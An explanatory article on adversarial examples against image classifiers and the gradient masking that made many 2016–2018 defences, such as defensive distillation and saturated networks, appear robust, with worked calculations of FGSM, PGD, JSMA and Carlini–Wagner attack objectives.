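# Gradient masking and the defences against adversarial examples, 2016 to 2018

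## Adversarial examples and the attacks known at the start of 2016

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier misclassify it. In the best-known case, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change that no person would notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they could find such a change for every image and every network they tried. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on the subject, which had 13,697 entries when the updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

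Between 2016 and 2018 researchers published many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers broke most of them within months. A common reason was gradient masking. The defence had made the model's gradients, the derivatives of its loss with respect to its input, useless to an attacker but had not removed the model's errors.

### What an image classifier computes

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers x, one per pixel (three per pixel in a colour image), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and these scores are the logits. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Z(x)ᵢ is the logit of class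 i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

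J(x, y) = −log F(x)ᵧ

With the three probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. During training, an algorithm called back-propagation works backwards from the loss through the layers to compute its derivative with respect to every weight. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. These derivatives form the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and the size of the entry gives the rate. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes the typical attack as finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises for a picture of an airplane,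 then changing the picture slightly in that direction.

Most experiments used one of three collections of images. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers trained on it are by far the hardest to defend.

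### The attacker's goal, budget and knowledge

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which security researchers call the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make a threat model a condition of scientific work on defences, because no experiment could contradict a robustness claim made without one.

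An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. The distinction matters most on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two breeds of sled dog.

The attacker must also keep the change small, since anyone can alter a classifier's answer by replacing the picture. Researchers measure the change δ = x′ − x with one of three norms:

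- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of Σᵢ δᵢ².
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, maxᵢ |δᵢ|.

The norms can rank the same two changes in opposite ways. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 measures 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Turning a single pixel from black to white measures 1 in all three. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the first change, and an L2 limit of 2 allows only the second. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Budgets are far larger on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either black or white. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

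None of these norms matches human vision well, and real attackers need not respect them. Carlini and colleagues defend their use because a model that fails against such limited changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though resisting the limited changes does not guarantee resistance to the realistic ones.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows the defence. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, either full probabilities or only labels. Even in the black-box case, Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that the defender must assume the attacker knows the design. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it with queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output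 does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

### Searching for the smallest change

The first attack, from Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the closest image that the network puts in a chosen class t. Written as an optimisation problem, it is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the network labels x + δ as t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The condition on the label is awkward, since a label jumps from one class to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty, which in Carlini and Wagner's version reads:

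minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + J(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises distance from the original image. If c is large, the image barely changes and may keep its old label, and if c is small, the image is classified as t but changes more than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the image with label t that is closest to the original. It uses a variant of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their limits. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss surface from successive gradients. Because a network's loss is not convex, the solver may not find the true minimum.

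Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small MNIST network that had an error rate of 1.54% on ordinary test images. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as strong, made the same network misclassify only 4.3% of images. Random noise rarely causes these errors, but a search that uses the network's gradient finds them easily.

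### One step along the sign of the gradient

L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the problem round: fix an L∞ budget ε, and raise the loss as far as possible within it. Close to x, the loss is roughly J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel i. Each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

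x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

It costs a single pass of back-propagation. For a targeted attack, one subtracts the sign of the gradient of J(x, t) instead.

For example, suppose a classifier with four inputs and weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) answers "yes" when w·x is positive, and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) gives w·x = 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly answers "yes", with probability 0.57. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.57) · w, or about (−0.85, 0.43, −1.28, 0.85), and its signs are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.1, the attack produces x′ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7). This gives w·x′ = 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.5 and lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.38, so the classifier now answers "no", although each input changed by only 0.1.

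The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and weights of size 1, FGSM at ε = 0.1 shifts the score by 78.4, whereas changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 2.8. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change that an L∞ budget allows. Their linear model for distinguishing threes and sevens had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same budget, a deeper network classifying all ten digits got 89.4% of the images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

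Researchers disagree about how linear networks are along this path. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the success of an attack that takes so little computation as evidence for the explanation, and Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. A network built from piecewise linear functions divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that there are more boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This result and Carlini and Wagner's can both be true, because a function can consist of many short linear pieces and still rise at a fairly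 steady rate. But neither supports the strict form of the explanation, in which each image has one linear region around it.

### Many small steps

If the slope changes along the way, one long step can overshoot. Two refinements of FGSM deal with this, and both came after the start of 2016. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each:

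x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

Here Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the legal range of brightness. On a scale of 255 levels, they changed each pixel by one level per step and took 20 steps when ε was 16. In their test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network even at the smallest values of ε, but reduced it little further until ε reached 32. The iterative method, aimed at the class the network rated least likely, made the network misclassify most images even at small values of ε.

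Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed this procedure in a more general frame under the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point to the nearest point within the budget. For an L∞ budget, this is the same clipping as before. For an L2 budget, it shortens δ to length ε whenever δ is longer, and attackers usually step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Mądry and colleagues also started each run from a random point within the budget and repeated it from several such points, so that one bad start would not decide the result. On the four-input classifier, PGD would end exactly where FGSM does, because the signs of that classifier's gradient never change.

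### Changing few pixels

The attacks so far alter every pixel slightly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels and so suits the L0 norm. The attack computes the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel and looks for pixels that would raise the target class while lowering the other classes combined. Few single pixels do both, so it searches for pairs that do so together. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, and brightening a second lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the label changes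 or it reaches the limit on altered pixels. On MNIST it reached the chosen class in 97% of attempts and changed about 4% of the pixels, or some 32 of 784.

DeepFool, another attack from the same months, treats the network as if it were linear. It computes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary, takes that step, and repeats from the new point. Carlini and Wagner note that it finds closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS does.

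### Judging a defence by attacking it

The statement "this model is robust at ε" applies to every image within the budget, which is too many to check. For a single CIFAR-10 photograph, a budget of 8 brightness levels allows 17 possible values for each of 3,072 numbers, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. As Carlini and colleagues point out, if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker needs only one. A mathematical proof would settle whether a model is robust, but in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) judged such methods to be at an early stage. The available tools covered only small neighbourhoods of particular images, and some relied on assumptions that an adversarial example could violate, so the practical way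 to test a model was to attack it.

Such a test is lopsided because an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that none exists, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A single adversarial example within the budget proves that the model errs on that input, whatever method produced it. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example to find, or the search may have failed because it used too few steps, an ill-chosen loss, or a gradient that was zero or pointed the wrong way. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack could lower it.

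Defensive distillation became the standard cautionary example for evaluating defences. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Nine months later, Carlini and Wagner reached a 100% success rate against the same defence, which showed that the earlier figure had measured the weakness of one attack. An attack that exceeds the defender's stated budget, however, does not refute the defender's claim, because the claim covers only attacks within that budget.

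### The main works from 2015 to 2018

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes 29 attacks and 20 ways of hardening a model. The table lists those most relevant to gradient masking. It includes *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which presented a way to make adversarial objects that still fool a classifier from a new angle. Researchers later used the method to break randomised defences. The dates are for the first posting, often months before the conference version.

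| First posted | Work | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Defensive distillation (Papernot and colleagues) | trained a second network on the probabilities produced by a first |
| February 2016 | Black-box attack with a substitute model | trained an imitation of the target and used the imitation's gradients |
| July 2016 | Basic iterative method (Kurakin and colleagues) | repeated the FGSM step, and fooled a classifier through a phone camera |
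| August 2016 | Attacks on logits (Carlini and Wagner) | broke defensive distillation |
| April 2017 | Feature squeezing | flagged inputs whose prediction shifts when the image loses detail |
| May 2017 | Ensemble adversarial training | trained on single-step examples made for other models |
| May 2017 | Attacks on ten detectors | evaded detectors by including them in the attack objective |
| June 2017 | PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | trained networks on PGD examples |
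| July 2017 | Expectation over transformation (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*) | averaged gradients over random transformations of the input |
| February 2018 | Obfuscated gradients (Athalye and colleagues) | broke six of nine defences from one conference completely and a seventh in part |
| March 2018 | Adversarial logit pairing | trained a network to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits |
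| July 2018 | Re-evaluation of adversarial logit pairing | broke that defence with a longer PGD attack |
| December 2018 | Feature denoising | added denoising layers to ImageNet networks trained on PGD examples |

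## Defensive distillation and gradients that vanish

Distillation trains one neural network on the outputs of another. Engineers first used it for compression, because a small network trained on a large one's probabilities can nearly match the large one's accuracy. In November 2015 Papernot and colleagues turned it into a defence by giving the second network the same architecture as the first. Their method, defensive distillation, needed no adversarial examples during training and did not slow the finished classifier.

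### Training at one temperature, testing at another

The defence divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures even out the probabilities. At T = 10, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The procedure has four steps:

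1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on every training image, still at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

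Papernot and colleagues expected two benefits. An ordinary label demands a probability of 1 for the correct class even when a digit looks like two different ones, and they thought that this made networks overconfident. Soft labels would correct that. High temperatures would also make the network smoother, meaning that its output would change less when a pixel changes. The derivative of a probability with respect to pixel k is:

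∂Fᵢ/∂xₖ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σⱼ Fⱼ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xₖ − ∂Zⱼ/∂xₖ)

For fixed logits, raising T shrinks this derivative. The authors supposed that the weights would keep the smoothness after T returned to 1, but they called this an intuition and left formal analysis to future work.

The argument fails because training changes the logits. A network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0 to output 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 100, and these larger logits cancel the factor 1/T. They stay large when T returns to 1. Changing the temperature also cannot alter any label, since dividing every logit by T leaves the largest one largest. The distilled network therefore has the same adversarial examples at T = 1 as at T = 100.

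### The reported protection

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA, the attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. They took 100 test images from each collection and tried to turn every image into each of the nine wrong classes, altering at most 112 input values. The share of successful attempts fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
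|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation at T = 20 barely changed accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. By the authors' measure, the average share of an MNIST image that the attack had to alter grew from 1.55% to 13.79%. They also reported gradients smaller by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took as evidence of a smoother model. They argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model and it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the defence.

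Some of these figures fit a different explanation. Distillation at T = 1 also trains the second network on soft labels, but it barely hindered the attack on MNIST and did not hinder it at all on CIFAR-10, so the protection came from the temperature. The defence was also meant to curb overconfidence, but raising the temperature made the network more confident. On CIFAR-10, the average probability given to the correct class, counting every misclassified image as zero, rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, the network's average confidence on the images it classified correctly was above 99%.

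The gradients were also suspiciously small. On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network trained at T = 100 had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵.

### How the gradient rounds to zero

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the growth of the logits by summing the absolute values of all ten for each MNIST image. This sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

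The effect on an attacker follows from the derivative of the cross-entropy loss. Substituting the softmax into J = −log F(x)ᵧ gives:

J = −Z(x)ᵧ + log Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to logit i is −1 if i is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ), which is the probability Fᵢ. Together they give:

∂J/∂Zᵢ = Fᵢ − 1 for the correct class, and Fᵢ for every other class

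The gradient at the logits is the vector of probabilities minus a label vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Back-propagation multiplies each entry by the derivative of the corresponding logit with respect to the pixels and adds up the results. If a network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, every entry is zero and so is the input gradient.

Suppose a network with two classes outputs the logits 8 and 0 for an image of the first class. The probabilities are 0.99966 and 0.00034, and the gradient at the logits is (−0.00034, 0.00034). FGSM works just as well with such small values because it uses only the signs of the input gradient. If the network is instead trained at T = 100 until it gives the same probabilities at that temperature, the logits become 800 and 0. At T = 1 the second probability is then exp(−800), or about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which is stored as zero in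 both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The stored gradient is (0, 0). Since zero has no sign, FGSM returns the original image, the network classifies it correctly, and the experimenter records a failed attack.

The first entry becomes zero long before the second. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 differs from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits reaches roughly 17. The other probability rounds to zero only when the gap reaches about 104.

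Defensive distillation does not need a second network. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained single networks at a high temperature on the ordinary labels and then set T to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks matched defensively distilled ones in accuracy and resistance to attack, so the soft labels that had motivated the method made no measurable difference.

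### Dividing the logits by T

An attacker who knows the weights can undo the enlargement by computing gradients on softmax(Z(x)/T) and then giving the resulting image to the real network. Carlini and Wagner did this in July 2016, eight months after the defence appeared. They rebuilt the defence for MNIST and attacked it with a modified JSMA.

Distillation stops both versions of JSMA, for different reasons. The first version, which Papernot and colleagues had used against their distilled networks, differentiates the probabilities. It fails because those derivatives round to zero. The second differentiates the logits, which avoids the softmax and its rounding. It looks for pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the other logits, and it fails because it treats every logit as equally important. Suppose changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely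 class's logit by 15. The attack rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class has a probability of practically zero with or without the change.

Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits. But enlargement alone cannot be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies all the derivatives by 100, which changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pixels. The explanation must also assume that the logits of very unlikely classes vary more relative to the other logits in distilled networks.

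Their modified attack differentiates the probabilities after dividing the logits by T. It also replaces JSMA's product of two terms with a difference, and picks one pixel at a time instead of a pair. With F̂ for the probabilities at temperature T and t for the target class, it chooses the pixel p that maximises:

2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

Probabilities add up to 1, so the sum on the right is zero. The rule therefore amounts to changing whichever pixel raises the target's probability fastest.

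The modified attack reached its target in 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The original attack had succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts at that temperature. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool. In August 2016 they published stronger attacks that work directly on the logits, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the training temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

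### The dispute over FGSM

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), who had helped develop the defence, responded in July with results for another attack, FGSM. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, they ran it with ε = 0.3 on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

A zero gradient is enough to produce this result, and Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, later confirmed that it does. When they ran FGSM on networks distilled at T = 50, most of the images it returned for MNIST and a collection of printed letters were identical to the originals. Against changes computed on a different network, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

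In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported that FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by T, and wrote that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon". They cite Papernot and McDaniel's report for the observation, but that report describes only FGSM without the division.

Later experiments make the puzzle look less important. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried the targeted form of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. Without any change to the logits, the distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as the others. Katzir and Elovici found the same contrast between targeted and untargeted FGSM on networks that distinguished only two digits. This surprised them at first, because moving an input out of one of two classes puts it in the other, so both forms have the same goal.

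Saturation makes the gradient of the untargeted loss vanish, but not that of the targeted loss. If the second class is the target in the example with logits of 800 and 0, the gradient at the logits is still the probabilities minus the label vector, but the label is now the target's: (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). This gradient is as large as it can be because the output is saturated. Katzir and Elovici prove that, as T grows, the untargeted gradient tends to zero while the derivative of the targeted loss with respect to the target's logit tends to −1.

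This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, who found that the targeted L-BFGS attack also failed on distilled networks. The order of operations probably explains the difference. A program that computes the target's probability first stores it as zero and gets no usable gradient from back-propagation, while one that simplifies the logarithm and the softmax into one formula before differentiating gets the −1. If so, whether the defence appeared to work could depend on a detail of the software. This doesn't explain why dividing the logits would fail to make FGSM work, when it did make JSMA work.

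Katzir and Elovici draw a much broader conclusion from their proof, that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network impossible to train. Their reason is that training also relies on a large gradient whenever the output disagrees with the label. This is a good argument against defences that work by removing gradients, but it does not rule out robust networks in general. A network can have a large, accurate gradient and still have no adversarial example within the attacker's budget.

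### The revised defence of 2017

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), the original defence's first two authors, accepted this diagnosis in May 2017. They wrote in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that the method destroyed the gradients that attacks such as FGSM and JSMA need but did not reduce the model's error. They added that attackers could get around it by using optimisation attacks with better objectives or by making adversarial examples on a substitute model.

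Their new version keeps T at 1 throughout and takes its extra information from the first network's uncertainty. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, normally operates only during training. Here it stays on while the first network processes each training image 20 times, and the variance of the logits across those passes measures the network's uncertainty. The second network has an additional "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. If r is an image's variance divided by the largest variance in the training set, its new label assigns 0.9r to the outlier class and 1 − 0.9r to the correct class. An image with r = 0.5 gets 0.45 and 0.55, and above r = 0.56 the outlier class has the larger share. They also added a term to the training loss that depends on the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.

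They tested this version only on MNIST. It classified 97.28% of ordinary images correctly, against 98.41% for an undefended network, and wrongly assigned fewer than 1% to the outlier class. Three attacks had fooled the undefended network on 90.8% to 96.0% of images. The new network recognised or rejected a large share of the examples from two of them, the FGSM family and JSMA, when the change had an L2 norm below 4. The third, an optimisation attack taken from Carlini and Wagner's August paper, still fooled the new network at some settings.

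Adversarial examples made on other networks fooled the defended network about as often as those made on the defended network itself. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that the new version masked its gradients less. That is reasonable, because if masking were the only protection, the examples made on other networks should have succeeded far more often. The test is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the defence, since it used existing attacks, none of which was designed to exploit the uncertainty labels.

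Surveys still include the original method. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it as a notable approach with critical weaknesses, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends combining it with adversarial training and detection. The 2016 experiments give little reason to expect a benefit from this combination, because the distilled network was no harder to attack than an ordinary one once the attacker rescaled its logits.

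### Saturated networks

Gradients can also vanish inside a network, before the softmax. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) caused this on purpose in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They were inspired by the branching input fibres of biological neurons, which tend to behave like switches. These fibres tend to be either well below a threshold or well above it, so a small disturbance rarely flips them. To imitate this, they added a training penalty that pushed every artificial neuron into the flat part of its activation function. The sigmoid function, for example, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

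The results on MNIST looked excellent. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, a saturated sigmoid network kept 94.43% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary one and 81.71% for one trained on FGSM examples. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.45%. The networks also withstood longer, targeted searches. In one attempt to turn a 3 into a 7, the network still gave the right answer after 30 million steps of Adam, a standard gradient method. L-BFGS failed in most cases after 1,000 iterations. Nayebi and Ganguli attributed the robustness to flatness, meaning that large changes to an image had little effect on the output.

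Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, traced the FGSM result to numerical limits. They trained their own saturated sigmoid network and found that more than 98% of its gradient entries were exactly zero, while the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left them unchanged. On the images with a nonzero gradient, it succeeded 62% of the time.

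Brendel and Bethge's remedy resembles the division by T. The slope of a sigmoid with output s is s(1 − s), which is exactly zero once the computer rounds s to 1, and back-propagation multiplies by this slope at every layer. They made the sigmoids less steep, but only while computing the gradient. The neurons' outputs stayed close to 0 or 1, but the slopes became large enough to store. They then tested the resulting images on the original network, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% under ordinary FGSM to 1.7% under the stabilised version. In a second network, built from rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), the softmax had saturated as in distillation. Scaling down the last layer while computing the gradient lowered accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%.

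Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. They also did not repeat the long targeted searches. A targeted loss avoids saturation in the softmax but not in the hidden layers, where zero slopes could have made those searches fail too. But Nayebi and Ganguli reported that the image kept changing during the 30 million steps, so the gradient cannot have been exactly zero throughout. Rounding errors may have determined the direction of the search, but neither paper establishes whether they did.

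### The same failure after 2018

Any classifier can gain this kind of protection without retraining. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying a classifier's logits by a large constant drives the cross-entropy gradient towards zero without changing its predictions. In a CIFAR-10 defence published in 2019, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero and that 100 steps of PGD achieved little. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, the same attack found far more errors.

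The right correction can also be to scale the logits up. *Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training*, a later defence, gives some training examples more weight than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied that model's logits by 10 during the attack, which strengthened its gradients and got past the defence.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, remove the need for an attacker to guess the constant. They rescale each image's logits so that the gap between the two largest always equals a chosen number t. With t = 1, the gap of 800 in the earlier example shrinks to 1, and the wrong class's probability rises from a value stored as zero to 0.27. An earlier version of the method set t to 1 based on experiments. The 2025 paper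 derives the value that minimises the relative error from rounding and underflow, with separate analyses for targeted and untargeted attacks before and after they succeed. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting loss produced stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy and three other losses designed to avoid cross-entropy's failures.

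## Attack objectives built on logits

Dividing the logits by a constant fixes the cross-entropy loss, but the attacker has to find a suitable constant. In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem with attacks that compare the logits directly and never compute a probability. They chose this design after testing seven attack objectives.

### Seven ways to express the goal

The attacker still wants the smallest change δ that makes the network output class t. L-BFGS had replaced the condition on the label with a cross-entropy penalty, and Carlini and Wagner asked which penalty works best. They looked for a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network labels an image as t. The condition on the label then becomes f(x + δ) ≤ 0, which can move into the quantity to be minimised:

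minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here c multiplies the penalty instead of the distance, so a large c favours reaching the target over staying close to the original.

The table lists the seven candidates as they appear in the final version of the paper. F* is the largest probability and Z* is the largest logit among all classes other than t. Softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of max(e, 0). The last two columns give results for 1,000 MNIST images with randomly chosen target classes.

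| Objective | Formula as printed | Success | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −J(x′, t) + 1 | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | max(F* − Fₜ, 0) | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | softplus(F* − Fₜ) − log 2 | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | −log(2Fₜ − 2) | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6 | max(Z* − Zₜ, 0) | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7 | softplus(Z* − Zₜ) − log 2 | 100% | 3.53 |

Two of these formulas have the wrong sign. Since J(x′, t) is −log Fₜ, f1 equals log Fₜ + 1. This is 0.89 when the target has a probability of 0.9 and −3.6 when it has a probability of 0.01, so minimising f1 would drive the image away from the target. The formula for f5 takes the logarithm of 2Fₜ − 2, which is never positive, so f5 is undefined. (f4 is also slightly off, because a class can win with a probability below 0.5.)

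The errors probably arose in revision. The first version of the paper defined untargeted objectives in terms of the correct class s, with f1 as log Fₛ + 1 and f5 as −log(2 − 2Fₛ). Both fall, as they should, when the correct class loses probability. The natural correction of f5 for a target class t is −log(2Fₜ), which is the cross-entropy loss for t minus log 2. Reversing the sign of f1 also gives that loss plus a constant. Adding a constant doesn't affect a minimisation, so the corrected f1 and f5 would be the same attack. But the results in the table for f1 and f5 differ by about 20%, so the program that produced them must have computed something else for at least one of the two.

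### What the comparison found

For each image and objective, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each value. The three objectives built on differences or thresholds of probabilities, f2 to f4, failed on about half the images. Against the hardest target class for each image, they succeeded 17% to 24% of the time. Saturation is again the cause, because these objectives have almost no gradient on an image that the network classifies confidently. Their mean distances cover only successful attempts, so the 3.22 for f2 does not show that it is better than f6.

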